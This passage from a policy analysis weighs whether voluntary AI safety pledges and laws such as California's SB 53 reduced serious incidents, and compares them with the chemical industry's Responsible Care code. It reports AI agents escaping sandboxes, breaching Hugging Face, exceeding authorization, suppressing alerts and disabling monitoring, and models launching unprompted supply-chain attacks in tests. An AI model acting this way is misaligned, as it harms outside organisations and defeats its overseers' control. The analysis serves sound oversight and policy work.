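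| 20 September | An OpenAI agent left its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September | OpenAI's August pledges on monitoring and isolation |
| Reported in October | Agents working inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | By early October | Early October | OpenAI's August pledges on monitoring |
| Reported in October | An Alibaba model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test | Cohere, another developer, reported it | October | None of the White House promises, which Alibaba did not make |

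Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure of the September escape. California's complaint cited OpenAI's October finding about monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported the Alibaba case.

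None of these events is known to have killed anyone, though some allegations about people's use of released models do involve deaths. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the complaint cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT was dangerous. That allegation is about the product in general, and the case would be much stronger if OpenAI had known what this user was planning, because it could then have warned the police. None of the eight White House promises committed a company to warn anyone about a dangerous user. The closest was the promise to empower trust and safety teams, which sets no rule for when a team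 should call the police.

### Promises to test, but not to contain the tests

OpenAI ran its July test to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release. In that sense, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during the test, OpenAI was keeping its 2023 promise to test for dangers.

A promise to test affects the incident count, because more tests create more chances for an incident. Suppose a developer used to test two models a year for hacking ability and, after signing, tests ten. If better sandboxes halve the chance of an escape in each test, the expected number of escapes still rises to two and a half times what it was. The public may still be safer, because the developer learns about dangerous abilities before millions of people can use them. But the tests also have victims, and the 2023 promises did not address the harm to them.

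Most of the 2023 promises also applied at or near release, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Seoul promise covered development, but it would have stopped work on that model only if OpenAI had judged that no safeguard could keep the risk below its own threshold. The promise on weight security came closest to covering what agents do inside a company. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an agent with that access is arguably the kind of insider the promise was meant to guard against.

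OpenAI's findings are strong evidence that safeguards were weaker in internal tests than in released products. The company did not apply ChatGPT's protections to the July tests. In a later experiment with the same kind of test, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

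OpenAI did monitor many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents before July. There is also a good reason to run some tests without a product's safeguards. In a test of how well a model can hack, filters that refuse hacking requests would make a dangerous model look harmless. The developer therefore has to rely on the sandbox and on monitoring from outside. In July the monitoring was absent and the sandbox had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

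The September accord fills this gap on paper, since its controls apply during training as well as deployment. The wording probably reflects what its signatories learned from the July attack.

### What the companies did without a court order

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. It locked away the weights of the research model, delayed large training runs, and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it meant to release. The reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

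OpenAI said these steps brought significant cost and delays to its research, and it moved staff onto security and safety. A company that cared only about appearances could have apologized and continued training. But it is hard to credit the earlier promises for the pauses, because OpenAI had no published rule that an escape of this kind would stop its training, and it decided for itself how long to pause.

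Officials also applied pressure before any court issued an order. In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI had already stopped those tests by then, which counts in favour of voluntary action. For the later measures, nobody can separate what the company wanted to do from what it did to avoid regulatory action and lawsuits.

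On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI had written in August that, for the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was in that category and California's account is right, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about an hour and a half. Detection had still improved from weeks to minutes.

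OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its most advanced model. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This was the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product for something close to a safety reason. But customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone.

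In November, Inc. Russia mentioned reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was delayed. OpenAI had not linked the delay to the incidents. It released that version on 17 November, the day after California sued. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had resumed training only after cutting off its models' internet access. Cutting off access is a cruder measure than improving the sandbox, but an outside evaluator could check it more easily.

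### Investigations on the company's terms

OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack and let three outside researchers examine it. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that they had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

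The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, a period that includes the attack but not the late-May sightings or the detection on 19 July. The investigators could therefore examine how the agents behaved, but they were poorly placed to judge why OpenAI failed to act on its first warnings or took so long to notice the attack. Those questions matter most in deciding whether the company's safety promises changed its conduct, and most of the public evidence on them comes from OpenAI itself.

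A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR has also called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

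OpenAI went partway towards this in November with a pilot programme for the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Inc. Russia reported that they would get access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. These limits are understandable for code and weights, but they also let OpenAI exclude its worst episode from the study.

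### How many incidents there were

By mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, according to California's complaint, but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The larger number comes from tests and may include agents that reached the internet but did nothing harmful. IBTimes UK cautions that it does not mean 80 successful attacks.

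Inc. Russia's account also suggests that the public record is incomplete. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, some involving employees' personal data, and that most of these had not been public. Axios reported that top AI companies were probing tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). A count of every episode of unexpected behaviour will be hundreds of times larger than a count of only disclosed losses of control.

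Even a single attack is hard to count. The weekend attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, hundreds or thousands, depending on the unit. Hundreds of agents took part, according to the attorney general's office, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

Public incident databases do not solve these problems. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so their coverage depends on what journalists hear about. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, keeps a narrower ledger of harmful actions that agents took and their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the ledger held 59 public incidents as of 30 October 2026, all from July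 2025 to September 2026. Companies took a median of 70 days after the first harmful action to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

Recent months look safer in the ledger than they were, because the median incident took 70 days to become public. Incidents that began after 21 August had less time than that before the ledger's cut-off on 30 October. If companies continued to disclose at the same pace, more than half of those incidents were still missing at the cut-off. Anyone who plotted the ledger by month in November would therefore probably have seen a fall towards the end, and might have credited the September accord with it. The true median may be longer than 70 days, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies have yet to disclose.

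Incident databases can also overcount. After a series of technology failures in November, the US homeland security secretary said an unnamed industry contact believed superintelligent AI could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traced the failures to a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. Officials and the companies found no evidence of malicious AI, but a database built from headlines could easily have included all three failures.

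### Rates from simulated tests

Unlike the incident record, laboratory tests can provide a known number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models a simulated environment in which they could attack targets outside their task. It measured how often the models, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people then install. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

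These percentages are not rates of real attacks, because OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for Astra and the environment offered an opportunity that most real tasks do not. Converting 29.2% to a real-world rate requires knowing how often such opportunities arise and how often the safeguards fail. If one real task in 1,000 offered an opportunity and safeguards stopped half of the attempts, there would be about 146 attacks per million tasks. If one task in 100,000 offered an opportunity and safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, there would be about three attacks per 100 million tasks. Nobody has published good figures for either quantity.

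According to Cross, the same institute also ran a study on the live internet, in which agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs (8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate in that setting could plausibly have been from about 5% to 14%. The live internet is a more realistic setting than a simulation, but the institute still chose the tasks.

Such tests are most useful for comparisons. OpenAI had made the same public promises while developing both models, yet Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol, so the difference presumably comes from the models. A company's promises are of little direct use if its next model has a much greater tendency or ability to attack. OpenAI's experiment with ChatGPT's usual protections is closer to a causal test, because it compared the same kind of task with and without them. The hundredfold reduction is large enough to be interesting even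 if OpenAI, which measured it on its own models, somewhat overstated it. But the reduction came from a safeguard, and it could be credited to a promise only if the promise made the company use that safeguard. No promise did that before July.

### Did the promises help?

The public record does not show whether the promises lowered the rate of serious incidents. It has more information about how companies behaved after an incident than about how often incidents occurred.

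OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made all eight White House promises, and agents from all three still reached outside systems. OpenAI had the highest score for documented compliance in 2024 and was responsible for the best-known attack two years later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings. This is good evidence that high compliance did not prevent a serious incident, but weak evidence that the promises had no effect. The same companies might have had more incidents without them, and the promises included almost nothing about keeping tests contained.

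A more favourable view is that the promises limited the damage and brought the incidents into the open. OpenAI identified itself when Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts that embarrassed them. An industry used to publishing safety tests may find it easier to publish failures too. I find this more plausible for disclosure than for damage. → 

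Hugging Face contained the attack on its own, and the agents were looking for test answers. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more harm, and no promise would have stopped them. Disclosure also had limits, since Hugging Face had already gone to the police and most of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents stayed private.

A better answer would need a comparison group, but there is almost none because nearly all the leading developers signed the White House promises, the Seoul promises or both. Alibaba is outside the White House group, but a different company, Cohere, reported the incident with Alibaba's model, so a comparison of known incidents would mostly reflect how closely people were looking. The signatories' own record before the promises is no better as a baseline. No AI agent in early 2023 was capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the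 rate of such attacks was zero for reasons unrelated to safety policy.

California's figure of more than 80 losses of control also comes without the number of test runs, which matters because companies that test more will tend to have more incidents to report.

Models became more capable throughout the period, which could hide even a large benefit from the promises. OpenAI's researchers found that the rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a single training run that contributed to the July model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If more capable models made serious incidents ten times as likely per run, and the promises halved that risk, the observed rate would still have risen fivefold and the promises would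 seem to have failed.

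## The first binding laws for frontier AI

California already had a binding law for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when their AI agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European Union's rules for the most capable models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

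### A company's own promise, with a penalty attached

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

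When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These duties cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

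Companies must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and an imminent danger to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report critical safety incidents, but the section applies only to large developers and sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

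Suppose a developer's framework says that two outside teams will test every model for hacking ability before release, but the developer releases a model after only one team has tested it. In 2025, a developer that broke such a promise risked little more than criticism. Since January 2026, the attorney general has been able to sue it.

The company still decides what to promise. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. If the framework had promised "appropriate" outside testing, the same release would probably have been lawful. Because the penalty depends on what the company wrote, the law gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

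A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, nearly eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the committee, the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The smaller penalty is unlikely to deter companies by itself, since one with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The threat of a public lawsuit, in which the state can demand internal documents, is probably a stronger deterrent.

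### A break-in that injures nobody

The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the reporting duty. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly doesn't fit three of them. Two require a death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and nothing public suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

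The fourth kind doesn't require an injury, but it has three other conditions:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped through software flaws and left messages for one another, which defeated a control without obviously deceiving anyone. The monitors they might have deceived were not running.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack probably meets this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.
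- The model's conduct must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the act names unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for test answers.

OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, though the fourth category leaves room for argument. The main model was internal, but that would not have excused the company, because the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also seems to have found the definition too narrow. In September he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

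Even if the attack qualified, the 15-day deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day, two weeks before a report would have been due. The deadline would have mattered much more if the first sightings in late May had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, because the report would then have been due in mid-June, about a month before the attack.

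In October, OpenAI found that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to the fourth category, which describes subverting monitoring, and the agents were doing ordinary work. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

The duty to follow the framework may be more relevant to the July attack than the duty to report. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI had promised that monitoring in its framework, it breached the duty to follow the framework, whether or not the attack counted as a critical safety incident. Otherwise, the omission did not breach that duty.

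### Europe, New York and Illinois

| Instrument | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
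| EU code of practice | Write and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

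Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. CalMatters describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, says that California's law inspired both.

The European law differs most from the others because it regulates the risk itself. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* contrasts the European law's risk-governance obligations with California's duty to publish a framework. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has met California's duty, but the European Commission can object that the company has not reduced the risk enough. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

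Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way. Under the White House promises, by contrast, a company that stayed out had no duties.

Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured, so in this respect the code fits the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53 does. However, the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model chiefly responsible for the attack. A company whose internal model breaks into another company without hurting anyone could therefore have no clear duty to report it, in California because nobody was hurt and in Europe because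 the model was not placed on the market.

### Complaints, lawsuits and inquiries

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the coding model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards its framework required for such models. OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

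The dispute shows that an ambiguous sentence in a company's framework can now decide whether the company has broken the law. Before 2026, such a sentence could at most embarrass the company. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty in court.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes, SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

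The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. A voluntary safety statement can lead to legal liability if it misleads people, even when no law required the company to make it. OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

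California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, along with court orders and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, their combined penalties would be $400,000. If it instead counted each person misled by a safety claim as a violation, the penalties for a million people would be $2.5 billion per company. No court has yet ruled on the claims, how to count violations, or the penalties.

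Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law four days before the state filed its suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as halting further development. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

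In Europe, the Commission has begun with requests for information, which are among its mildest powers under the AI Act. A company can't safely ignore a request, because the Commission can fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. Even before anyone has proved a breach, the Commission could use these requests to learn how a company tests its internal models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. On 30 September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute for the FTC to enforce, but the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A company may be deceiving customers if it tells them it monitors all its agents but doesn't. The FTC would have to show that the claim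 was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions.

The FTC usually gets an order against a company first and can seek heavy fines if the company breaks it. In 2012, for example, Facebook accepted an order to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI developer could face a similar process over its safety claims, though it took seven years in Facebook's case.

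The FTC mostly can't act on vague promises, such as the one to "empower" safety teams. It also can't do much about a company that openly withdraws a promise, since customers then know the promise no longer holds. Like SB 53, deception law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise only what they are sure to do.

### What the first Californian report could show

The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor its first report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The report will cover incidents the office has reviewed and will probably give their total number. If the office chooses to publish the details, it could also show how many incidents involved internal use, how long companies took to report them and which of the four categories they fell into. Even a count by category would be useful, because nobody outside the state government knows whether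 companies have been using the fourth category.

The report won't give an incident rate, because the law doesn't require companies to say how many tests they ran or how many hours their agents worked. It also can't show a trend until there is a second report. Readers won't be able to look up the underlying filings, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to the copy of the law at Counsel Stack. The office may even have to leave out dates, because there are so few large developers that an approximate date such as "mid-July" could reveal which company had the incident.

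A total of zero is quite possible, but it would not show that 2026 was a safe year, because the best-known incidents may not qualify under the law. A total of five would be just as hard to interpret. Five companies might have had one incident each, or one unusually candid company might have reported everything it found while the others read the definition narrowly.

Widening the definition later would also make new counts incomparable with earlier ones. If the legislature made every loss of control during testing reportable, including OpenAI's 80 or more, the official count could jump from almost nothing to hundreds in a year. The office could reduce the confusion by also publishing a count under the old definition.

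These gaps matter because SB 53's main purpose, according to Ziosi, is to produce evidence for later policy. The act lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to verify their claims about those practices. It could produce useful evidence even if it prevented no incidents in its first year, but only if the state learns of the important incidents.

### Whether to go further

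In November 2026, California's government published proposals to move the state from enforcing companies' own promises to setting the rules itself. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The proposals have no legal force until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them.

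Under the White House accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a conflict of interest that the plans for auditors address. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs to keep their business. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel behind the proposals recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

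The panel also wants companies to report a wider range of incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. With these changes, the state might have learned of the first escapes in the OpenAI case around the end of May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But a shorter deadline only helps if someone in the company recognises that there is something to report, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do even in early July.

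Under the proposed shutdown power, officials could order a company to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power would depend heavily on better reporting. It would have been of little use in July, when officials didn't know that OpenAI's agents had escaped.

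Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also moved towards mandates. On 30 November, he published a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for mandatory rules. A mandate would answer the argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do, because a careful company would no longer have to stop alone. But this applies only to competitors within the law's reach, and a Californian statute has little power over a developer that trains and sells its models in China.

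In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of supporting regulation as a form of regulatory capture, using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economic logic is sound. A $5 million audit costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. A large company may gladly pay for an audit if the same requirement drives a smaller rival out of the market.

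SB 53 doesn't fit this charge very well. Anthropic supported the bill, but the bill's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the legislature had raised that threshold from $100 million in response to opponents. Most start-ups have no duties under the act. The charge would be stronger against California's new proposals if the state applied its baseline standards to every developer, as a headline on the governor's announcement suggests, or if the largest companies wrote those standards. The legislature could answer much of the objection by keeping a high revenue threshold.

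California has a financial reason to regulate the industry lightly. The L.A. Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the money has not stopped the state from acting, but it could still affect how strict the final standards are.

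The Cato Institute's Londono prefers self-regulation, and the best argument for it is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A rule that requires a useless test is worse than no rule if it takes engineers away from a useful test, and a legislature may need years to repeal the rule.

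This argument is much weaker against a duty to report than against detailed safety standards, since a company can tell the state that its agents have escaped even if nobody knows how best to contain them. If California had written detailed standards in 2025, they would probably have focused on released models, as most of the companies' own promises did. OpenAI could then have met every standard while running the July tests without its monitors.

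## Chemical plants: the Responsible Care code

The American chemical industry, unlike frontier AI, has thousands of plants, a legal duty to report the worst accidents, and a voluntary safety code, Responsible Care, that only some companies adopted. Researchers have therefore been able to estimate the code's effect on the accident rate.

### Why the industry wrote a code, and what it asked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to trade association figures cited by King and Lenox. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more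 harm to the others after Bhopal than it had before.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by launching Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the code in October 1989. Companies could stay out of the association, but members had to adopt the code. At the end of the 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

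The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered process safety, workers' health, pollution, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbours. Companies set their own targets and pace. Plants had to audit their own safety, and each company had to send the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressured those who had fallen behind.

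Very little happened to members that ignored the code. One member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently broke the code, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) wrote in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that it never did so. Slow members got offers of help.

An outside check in 1992 suggests that many members neglected even easy duties. The Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter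 of the plants were willing and able to supply the information.

The code seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after the industry introduced it, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. This protected members, but it also gave them less reason to police one another.

### Accidents at 2,963 plants

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* as the first study to test whether self-regulation reduced industrial accidents. They combined records on 1,867 companies and their 2,963 US plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Employers had to report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

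Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. This doesn't show that the code made plants more dangerous, because companies chose whether to join. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join.

To deal with this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed an instrument, a factor that makes companies more likely to join but has no other connection with accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law requires plants to cut these pollutants with the best available control technology.

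Suppose two companies each release 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year, including 80 tonnes of hazardous air pollutants at the first company and 20 at the second. Responsible Care calls for both to reduce their pollution. The first company has to pay for most of its reductions anyway, so joining adds little expense and brings some good publicity, while the second would take on a new expense. The first is therefore more likely to join, for a reason unrelated to the safety of its plants. If companies like the first then have fewer accidents than otherwise similar companies like the second, the code is a plausible cause.

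In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, companies with a higher share were more likely to join. It is harder to show that the share has no other connection with accidents. They point out that equipment for burning or absorbing pollutants before they reach the open air is different from machine guards and pressure controls. Separate agencies regulate the two kinds of equipment, with little coordination. Even if cutting these pollutants made the workplace healthier, the diseases they cause take years to appear and would not be counted as accidents.

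These reasons are good but not conclusive. Chlorine, for example, is a hazardous air pollutant that can also kill a worker in a single leak. The method understates the code's benefit if companies with a high share run more dangerous plants, and overstates it if strict pollution rules lead a company to hire better engineers who also prevent explosions.

The table shows accidents per 100 plants per year. The middle row covers accidents from leaks, pressure, fires or explosions, as well as those in which investigators cited a breach of a safety standard related to the code.

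| Kind of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without the code, estimated | Members with the code, estimated | Estimated effect of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 fewer |
| Process safety or code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 fewer |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 fewer (not significant) |

On this estimate, the code cut members' accidents by 69%. That would be an impressive result for an unenforced code, but there are several reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

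The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. For fatal accidents, which are the hardest to hide, the estimated effect is not significant even at 10%.

The estimate also implies that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate of non-members. Across all the years of data on members' plants, that comes to about 342 accidents, more than the 304 that members and non-members had combined. The researchers had already adjusted for plant size, industry and pollution, so although members may well have had riskier plants, the remaining unmeasured difference in risk would have to be very large.

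The middle row can't be right as it stands. Process safety and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so members could not have had 6.70 of them per 100 plants but only 4.31 accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the effect separately for each kind of accident, and wide margins of error probably explain the contradiction.

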